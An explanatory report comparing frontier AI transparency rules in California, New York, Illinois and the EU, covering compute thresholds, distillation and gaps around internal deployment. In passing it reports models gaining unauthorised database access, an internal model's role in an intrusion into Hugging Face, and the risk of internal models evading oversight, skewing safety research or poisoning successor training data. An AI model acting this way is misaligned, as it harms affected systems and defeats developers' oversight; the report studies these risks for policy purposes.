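# What frontier AI transparency laws and codes leave unobserved

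## What the laws and codes require developers to report

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish information about the dangers of those models or file it with a public authority. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar ones. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, imposes comparable duties, and a Code of Practice details how companies can meet them. Two of these four transparency regimes are not yet in force.

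The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, except that its requirements for a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit start on 1 January 2028. The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB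 Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Code of Practice is voluntary. Its chapter on these models, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, turns the four obligations into specific documents and deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta has not, and must show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide by Kodama and Chen (2026) for the testing organisation METR. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen write that the European Commission starts enforcement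 in August 2026.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. The California and New York laws stand until Congress or the courts act, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two statutes by the law firm Cooley.

### Why governments chose disclosure

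The company that builds a frontier model has most of the available information about the model's dangers. Its staff run the tests before release, read the logs, and are the first to see the model do something they did not intend. Outsiders usually first get access to the model on the day it goes on sale.

Lawmakers also face what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench policies that do not work, but if they wait until the harms are well documented, people will already have suffered them. According to the report, SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies produce evidence now that later laws can draw on. Because the companies have much of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies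 get powers to check their claims. There is already some evidence, as models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and have gained unauthorised access to external databases.

The California Legislature gave a plainer reason in the Act's opening findings. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so the state made reporting mandatory and standardised it. Legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they conceded in the findings that such companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

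New York's original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required yearly independent audits. The amended Act has neither provision, Cooley notes, and its maximum fines are lower, down from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

As a result, the three state laws require a large developer to follow the safety framework it wrote and published, but none of them forbids the release of a dangerous model as such. If a developer breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Auditors in Illinois will also check companies against the companies' own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)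 points out. How tightly the law binds a company therefore depends a good deal on whether its framework sets precise thresholds, because a vague framework gives an attorney general very little to enforce.

The European Code goes further, because its signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. They also set the criteria for that judgement, so the decision again depends largely on the company.

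So far, the "trust" half of "trust but verify" is better developed than the "verify" half. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of certain risk assessments, but SB 53 does not require developers to attach the full assessments. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives far more but may struggle to find enough people to read it all. When the Code came out, the independent experts who had chaired the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI Safety unit to 100 staff. The Carnegie group, which favours "trust but verify", writes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

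### The terms the regimes share

All three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by its developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the substantial duties apply only to large frontier developers.

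Catastrophic risk, in the same laws, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
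- evading the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information that is available elsewhere in much the same form do not count. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists New York's thresholds as 100 people and at least $100 million in computing costs, but those numbers come from the first version of the RAISE Act.

The European counterpart of the frontier model is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Harmful manipulation has no real counterpart in the state definition.

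Developers report most of the information in three documents. A frontier AI framework describes how a company assesses and manages catastrophic risk in general. The state laws require it to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and risks from the company's own use of its models. A transparency report covers a single model, and the developer publishes it when releasing that model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Many companies already publish such a report as a system card or model card, which the laws accept.

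The EU's Model Report is much more detailed. A signatory must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

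Internal use means a developer's use of its own model, for example to write code or do AI research. The state laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, and they define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. Internal use therefore does not trigger this report. Giving outside testers access to a model for evaluation does not count as deployment either.

A test can measure a model's capabilities or its propensities. A capability is something a model can do when it tries, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a program. A propensity is something it tends to do when it has a choice, such as deceiving the person who set the task. A model might be well able to deceive its users but hardly ever do so. The Code lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities as possible sources of systemic risk. The thresholds that the state laws require a framework to define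 concern capabilities.

### Five parts of a reporting duty

Every reporting duty specifies who is covered, what triggers a report, what it contains, who receives it, and how often it recurs. Under SB 53, for example, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Because these summaries are due on a schedule rather than when a model is released, they can cover models that never leave the company.

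| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Act binding; Code voluntary, with signatories following it since August 2025 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same thresholds | Providers of models on the EU market, by presumption those above 10²⁵ operations |
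| **Trigger** | Large-developer status (framework); release or substantial modification (transparency report); calendar (internal-use summary); critical safety incident | As California, plus developing or operating a frontier model in the state (disclosure statement) | As New York, plus a yearly audit | Placing a model on the market or a material change to its risks (Model Report); calendar; serious incident |
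| **Content** | Framework on ten topics; summaries of risk assessments; short incident reports | As California, with the framework "in detail"; owners and contacts in the disclosure statement | As California, with assessment summaries in machine-readable form; owners and contacts; audit report | Framework; detailed Model Report with test results and samples; incident reports with causes |
| **Recipient** | Public (framework, transparency report); Office of Emergency Services (the rest) | Public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Public; the state emergency management agency; attorney general (incidents and audit) | AI Office; public summaries where necessary |
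| **How often** | Framework review yearly; internal-use summary every three months or on a schedule the developer sets; incidents within 15 days | As California, but the office must agree to any other schedule; incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Framework review, disclosure statement and audit yearly; internal-use summary normally every three months; incidents within 72 hours | Framework assessment at least yearly; Model Report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; incidents within 2 to 15 days |

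The three American columns are nearly the same because New York and Illinois borrowed California's definitions, often word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the result as a de facto national standard. A company can use one compliance programme for all three states, with some adjustments. However, the New York and Illinois laws add less information about AI risk than two further laws might, because most facts that fall outside California's definitions also fall outside theirs.

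Some of the differences could still matter. New York's new office can add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, a power California did not give its agency. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. Because its requirements take effect at different times, transparency reports in 2027 must summarise assessments made under the company's framework, although Illinois will not yet require a framework. In practice a large developer will have one, because California requires it.

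Frameworks and transparency reports are public, though a company may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state in confidence, and all three laws exempt them from public-records requests. The public instead gets a yearly official report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. None of the three laws requires a similar public report on the internal-use summaries.

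The gap between what the regulator sees and what the public sees is even wider in Europe. The AI Office sees the Model Report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The public sees a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Few people outside the AI Office and the company will therefore read the most informative document in any of the four regimes. A company that has not signed the Code does not have to give the AI Office a Model Report in this form, but Kodama and Chen expect that it may face more requests for information because the Office will understand less about how it complies.

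### One model from training to fine-tuning

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue starts training its first frontier model in January 2028, when all these duties are due to be in force. It operates in all three states, has signed the Code, and plans from the start to sell the model in Europe. Training finishes at the end of March. From April to June, the company's engineers use the model internally to write software and run experiments. The company releases the model on 1 July and ships an upgrade in October after further training. In December, a customer fine-tunes the model on its own data.

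The first documents are due while the model is still in training. A company that starts a training run above 10²⁶ operations becomes a large frontier developer and must publish a framework. Before it develops the model in New York or Illinois, it must also provide a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts. In Europe, it must notify the Commission that the model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, complete its Framework within four weeks of that notice, and give the AI Office access to it within five business days. These documents cover the company and its procedures. The closest they come to describing the model is an estimate, in the European Framework, of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has already built.

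During the three months of internal use, the company must send each state one summary of any internal-use risk assessment. It sends the AI Office no new document at this stage, although the Code commits it to running lighter evaluations throughout development. The AI Office later learns some of what happened, because the Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models.

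The company has the most to report when it releases the model. It publishes a transparency report by 1 July, and a single system card can meet all three states' requirements. It must also give the AI Office the Model Report by that day. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

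The company itself judges whether the October upgrade requires a new report. The states require a new transparency report if the upgraded model is a "substantially modified version" of the old one, and the company's framework describes how it decides that. Under the Code, the company must update the Model Report before the upgrade goes on sale if the change materially undermines its earlier case that the risks were acceptable. If the company judges that neither condition holds, it can release the upgrade without a new report on the model. The next European update would then be due around 1 January 2029, six months after the original model's release.

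The customer's fine-tuning in December ordinarily requires no report, because the customer has not itself trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. Making a model available for others to modify counts as deployment, so the company's July transparency report covers its decision to allow modification, but not what the customer then makes. However, Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the New York law now applies to them.

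| Stage | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** (January to March) | Framework | Framework; disclosure statement | Framework; disclosure statement | Notification; Framework |
| **Internal use** (April to June) | Internal-use summary | Internal-use summary | Internal-use summary | – |
| **Release** (1 July) | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report | Model Report |
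| **Upgrade** (October) | New transparency report, if a substantial modification | New transparency report, if a substantial modification | New transparency report, if a substantial modification | Updated Model Report, if the case for acceptable risk is materially weaker |
| **Customer's fine-tuning** (December) | – | – | – | – |

Some duties run alongside these stages. The quarterly internal-use summaries continue after release for as long as the company assesses the risks of using its models in-house, and the first Illinois audit is due during the year. Incident reports can be due at any point, including before release. If the model caused a critical safety incident in May, while only the company's engineers had access to it, the company would have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. The European deadline depends on the harm: 2 days for a serious disruption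 of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

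## How size thresholds decide which models count

All four regimes start from training compute, the total number of operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train a model. A company whose models all stay below the state threshold of 10²⁶ operations owes the three states no reports under these laws, however capable the models are.

### Counting the operations

Compute appeals to lawmakers mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The usual rule of thumb is C = 6ND, where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because, for each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts the next token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. Many current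 models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these models N includes only the parameters used.

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 80 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (2×10¹¹) × (8×10¹³) = 9.6×10²⁵

This is 4% below the state threshold, but the developer's later training also counts. That includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it towards those that score well. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it about six, so each token takes 1.6×10¹² operations for this model. Reinforcement learning on 2.5 trillion tokens, about 3% as many as in the original run, would use up the remaining 4×10²⁴ operations. The Act doesn't make clear whether producing the attempts counts. If only the training does, the limit is about 3.3 trillion tokens.

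A model can therefore not be covered by the law when its original training run ends but become covered some months later. Successive upgrades add up toward the threshold in the same way if the developer keeps training the same base model.

The hardware gives a second estimate of a run's training compute. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak in the 16-bit number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 25,000 chips reach 10²⁶ operations in just under four months. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, and a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. Anyone who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can make this estimate without seeing the model.

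The example model exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵ almost tenfold. Crossing that threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and the provider can argue that its model poses none. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or reach match those of the larger ones. None of the three states gave its officials a comparable power to add a single model.

### Frontier models below the threshold

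Jared Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These include models that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting the later stages of training does not bring these models above 10²⁶ operations.

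Most of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier models, which are those above a compute threshold. Suppose Anthropic releases a model trained with 8×10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Anthropic is still a large frontier developer as long as it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold, so it must still publish a framework, but the framework only has to cover frontier models. The smaller model needs no transparency report, and Anthropic does not have to send the state a summary of the risks of using it in-house. If the model caused an incident, the Act would encourage a report but not require one. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models. The chapter on whistleblowers is broader, and protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks from any of the company's general-purpose models.

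Outsiders have to guess which models exceed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 are below 10²⁶ operations, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 are above it.

For now the public has probably lost little, because Anthropic publishes system cards regardless of the threshold. Opus 4.6 is on Nesov's list, and its system card includes the results of Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities. As a signatory of the European Code, Anthropic must also give the AI Office a Model Report on any model above 10²⁵ operations that it sells in Europe. But in the United States, it publishes system cards by choice. If its framework promises them for all its models, California could arguably fine it for breaking that promise. Anthropic could amend the framework, though, if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.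 A competitor whose equally capable models were all trained with less than 10²⁶ operations would not need a framework.

### How fast a capability drops below the line

Training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a capability first appears in a model trained with C₀ operations, a developer needs C₀/6ᵗ operations to reproduce it t years later. That amount falls to a threshold of T operations after log(C₀/T) / log 6 years.

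| Compute of the first model with the capability | Months until 10²⁶ is enough | Months until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 15 |
| 3×10²⁶ | 7 | 23 |
| 10²⁷ | 15 | 31 |

The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one, but at this rate it covers models with a given capability for only 15 months longer. The first company to reach the capability has to report on its model, but companies that reach it a year or two later, perhaps with weaker safeguards, may not have to.

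The number of months depends heavily on the assumed rate. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the 15 months would become 25. A single rate may also not hold at all sizes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his example, with invented numbers, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. Gains of this kind shrink as developers move to smaller runs, so the last steps down to a threshold could take longer than the table shows, although they would have to take very much longer to make a fixed threshold safe for a decade.

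### Distillation

Developers can also save compute by training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a method called distillation. The student acquires part of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Whether the student counts as a frontier model can depend on whether its compute total includes the teacher's.

Suppose a company trained a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters, using 3×10²⁶ operations. The teacher generates 5 trillion tokens of training text for a student model. At two operations per active parameter per token, this takes another 5×10²⁴ operations. Training the student takes 5×10²⁵ operations.

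| What counts | Total for the student | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 5×10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Plus the teacher's writing | 5.5×10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Plus the teacher's own training | 3.55×10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 does not mention distillation. It adds up the computing used for the original training run and for any changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". A student is normally a new model rather than a changed version of its teacher, so on the most natural reading the computing used to train the teacher does not count. It is less clear whether the computing the teacher uses to write the student's training text counts. The first version of New York's RAISE Act specifically covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The definition that New York and Illinois took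 from California contains no such rule.

In Europe, a recital to the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in training compute, which suggests that the middle row applies. The recital does not mention training the model that generates the data. The difference matters less in Europe, because a student model has to be fairly small to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP.

The states' omission could be large, since a company can distil from its own unreleased models. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have gained some of its ability through distillation from Mythos 5. If so, a model could gain abilities from a teacher well above the size threshold and still need no transparency report in California.

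### Revenue and location

A developer that passes the compute test faces a revenue test, which determines how much it must report. According to its own analysis, the California Assembly's privacy committee added the revenue test, initially set at $100 million a year, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The final Act raised the limit to $500 million.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and still not be a large frontier developer. California would require it to provide a transparency report with basic facts if it released the model, and to report critical safety incidents. It would not need a framework or have to disclose any risk assessment. SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not fine the laboratory under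 that law for failing to report an incident.

The test also lags, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that passed $500 million in March 2027 would become a large frontier developer in January 2028. The test counts affiliates' revenue, so a big company can't escape it by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory or both are under common control. The EU's presumption has no revenue test.

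Location also limits which models these laws reach. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention location, so read literally it includes a company in Beijing or Paris that has trained a large enough model. To enforce the law, however, California's attorney general would have to sue a firm that may have no staff or assets in the state. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated there, and the EU's duties begin when a provider places a model on the European market. A company that trains a model abroad and keeps it for its own use can stay outside both, even if an accident with that model would do harm in New York or Europe.

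### The case for a simple line

A compute threshold still has practical advantages. A developer knows before it spends money on training whether the law will apply, most companies can see at once that it won't apply to them, and an outsider with information about the chips can check. When the California Department of Technology does its required yearly review of the definitions, it must likewise consider whether they are simple, can be applied early and can be verified by outsiders. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the combination of compute and revenue tests for its clear and narrow scope, but argues that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

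Some critics fear that the compute threshold will be too low. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would set it at 10²⁵ operations. He warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed limit, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. Kaplan's post, published four days after those remarks, makes the comparison look doubtful, because most of the year's Claude models were less than ten times above the proposed limit. Sacks's concern about startups is better founded, because plenty of them can afford a $14 million training run. But a revenue test could exempt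 them from the costly duties, as it does in California, without raising the compute threshold to a level at which frontier models go unreported.

California's Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations on the size threshold by 1 January 2027, but it cannot change the threshold itself. In November 2026 the Governor proposed baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If lawmakers adopt them, model size may matter less for some duties. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

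### Measuring capability instead

A law could cover models based on their capabilities, regardless of how much compute they took. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes one possible measure, an index that combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on one scale of difficulty, so not every model has to take every test. A score above a fixed threshold could trigger the reporting duties, and training more efficiently would not help a developer avoid them. However, a general score may miss a model that is mediocre at most things but very good at, say, virology.

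Thresholds for particular dangers are closer to what the laws are about, but it is hard to tell when a model has reached one. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, the company stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. That may be fine for a company's own planning, but if a legal duty had started on the day the threshold was met, Anthropic and the regulator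 could have argued for months about the date.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring models more precisely, by how well they predict text after their original training run and before reinforcement learning. If a model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ at each of n positions, its loss is L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ and its perplexity is eᴸ. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposed that each laboratory commit not to cross limits based on loss and other measurements until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached certain milestones. He was not proposing a reporting rule, but such a rule could use the same measure.

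Perplexity improves when training becomes more efficient, but the amount of compute used does not reflect that gain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, a commentator from METR, who thinks perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but had three objections. Perplexity misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. And a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. The figures in the post, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, bear out the first objection. They pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

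| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o3 scores 12 points higher. A trigger set at a loss of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o1 and o3, which are stronger. On this evidence, loss alone would be a bad replacement for the compute threshold, since SB 53 at least counts the operations spent on reinforcement learning. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the figures can't be compared between companies, and a regulator would need a common test text that no developer had trained on.

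The objection that companies could use reinforcement learning to avoid a size threshold is weaker when the threshold triggers a reporting duty than when it limits development. Few companies would redesign their training to avoid writing a document.

Kaplan would rather track a combination of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what a regulator wants to know, but measuring them requires testing the finished model, and a law cannot use the result of a test to decide who has to run it. The law first needs a criterion that is easier to measure, such as compute. It could require testing above a low compute threshold and fuller reporting for models that turn out to be dangerous, whatever their size.

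The low threshold would then have to keep falling. If it fell sixfold a year from 10²⁶ in September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, it would reach about 1.2×10²⁵ by December 2026, close to the EU's existing threshold. Each cut would also cover more companies that have never built anything dangerous, and they would have to pay for tests to show that they haven't.

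## Models used inside the company before or without release

California, New York and Illinois do not require a transparency report for a model that only its developer uses, even if the model is far above every compute threshold. The company can have the model write its software, run its experiments and help train the model's successor without telling the public that the model exists.

### What changes when the users are employees

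Customers use a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, through an interface where the developer filters and logs what they do. Employees often use a much less restricted version. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and are more useful for research. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer's model would get, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code, starting training runs and calling on other AI systems. An employee with enough access can rewrite the model's standing instructions, and could direct it towards a harmful goal on purpose or through a badly written prompt.

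Requiring less disclosure about internal models is partly reasonable. The company knows who its employees are and can switch the model off, so the risk that a stranger will use it to plan an attack is lower than with a public model. Other risks are higher, because a model that misbehaves can do more damage if it has access to the training code than if it can only answer questions in a chat window.

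Much of the work that models do inside the company also goes into building the next model. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code. Sam Altman set OpenAI targets of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. A flaw in a model that does this work can spread to its successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model with goals of its own, or one that an attacker has compromised, could skew safety research, leave exploitable holes in code or poison the next model's training data.

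People outside a company cannot observe how its internal models behave, so they depend on the company for that information. When a public model misbehaves, users complain, academics test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the developer cooperates.

### How long models stay inside

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff could use for six months before its public release in 2023. Under California's current law, a large developer that used a model internally for that long before release would normally send the state two confidential summaries and publish nothing about the model until it was released.

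A more recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used widely in the later stages of its development in 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model for misaligned behaviour before opening it to wide internal use. The company also disclosed that staff who used it were on average four times as productive. It published test results, including a large jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks, before releasing the model. All of this was voluntary. The state laws require a transparency report to give the release date but not the date internal use began, so outsiders can work out how long a model was used internally before release only if the company volunteers that date.

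Other models become known through their results. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. In December, GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. OpenAI chose to publish these proofs. Had it used the models only for its own research, outsiders might not have known how strong they were. An accident revealed more about another model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) recounts OpenAI's report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

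### What the state laws require

Internal use does not count as deployment under SB 53, but the law deals with it separately in four places:

- A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
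- Incident reports must note whether the incident was associated with internal use.
- The company must send the state the quarterly summaries of its internal-use risk assessments.

New York and Illinois have nearly the same provisions.

None of the laws defines "extensively". If 30 researchers use a new model for two months and the company then gives it to 3,000 engineers, the review might be due at the start, at the expansion or somewhere in between. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't specify whether to count users, hours, integration with other systems or reliance on the results. A company could define the word in its framework, but the attorney general can fine it for breaking that framework, so a precise definition mainly exposes the company to fines.

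Kwon and Casper call this the most notable undefined boundary. It may matter a little less than they suggest, because the word appears only in the clause about the review. The duties to cover internal use in the framework and to send quarterly summaries apply to any internal use of a frontier model, extensive or not.

Extensive internal use could be defined by the total computing a model uses while it works, a limit Kwon and Casper suggest, which would be harder to game than a company's own description. Suppose the limit were 10²⁴ operations. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4×10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so it could write 2.5 trillion tokens before reaching the limit. Ten thousand copies writing 50 tokens a second each would reach it in 58 days, and a thousand copies in 19 months. A single copy would take about 1,600 years, even if it had permission to change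 the training code, which might be the most dangerous use. The definition could instead depend on whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria are closer to the risk, but regulators would have to trust the company's answers.

The quarterly summaries are the only regular reports on internal use that the state laws require, and the companies decide most of what goes into them. The laws require a summary of "any assessment" but don't list what it must contain or require companies to attach test results, methods or logs. A company could apparently write that it had assessed its internal coding agents, found the risk low and improved its monitoring, without naming a model or giving a number. It is unclear what a company would have to send if it made no new assessment in a quarter.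 California's officials may pass these reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and New York's office may also share them within government. Neither law gives the recipients a way to check whether a summary is accurate.

The summaries are also limited to catastrophic risk, and the legal definition of that risk does not list faster AI research among the dangers. A company whose internal models had doubled the pace of its research would have to report this only if its own assessment linked the speed-up to one of the listed dangers.

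### The dispute over Europe

The AI Act does not state whether it covers a model used only inside the company that developed it, and lawyers disagree. The argument starts from the distinction between a model, which is the trained network, and an AI system, which is a model combined with software that lets it receive instructions and act on them. For example, a coding agent is an AI system, and the language model inside it is a general-purpose AI model.

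Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers companies "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so the Act seems to cover internal use of systems but not of models. Article 3 supports this reading, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the reading is right, a company has no obligations under the Act for a general-purpose model it never places on the market.

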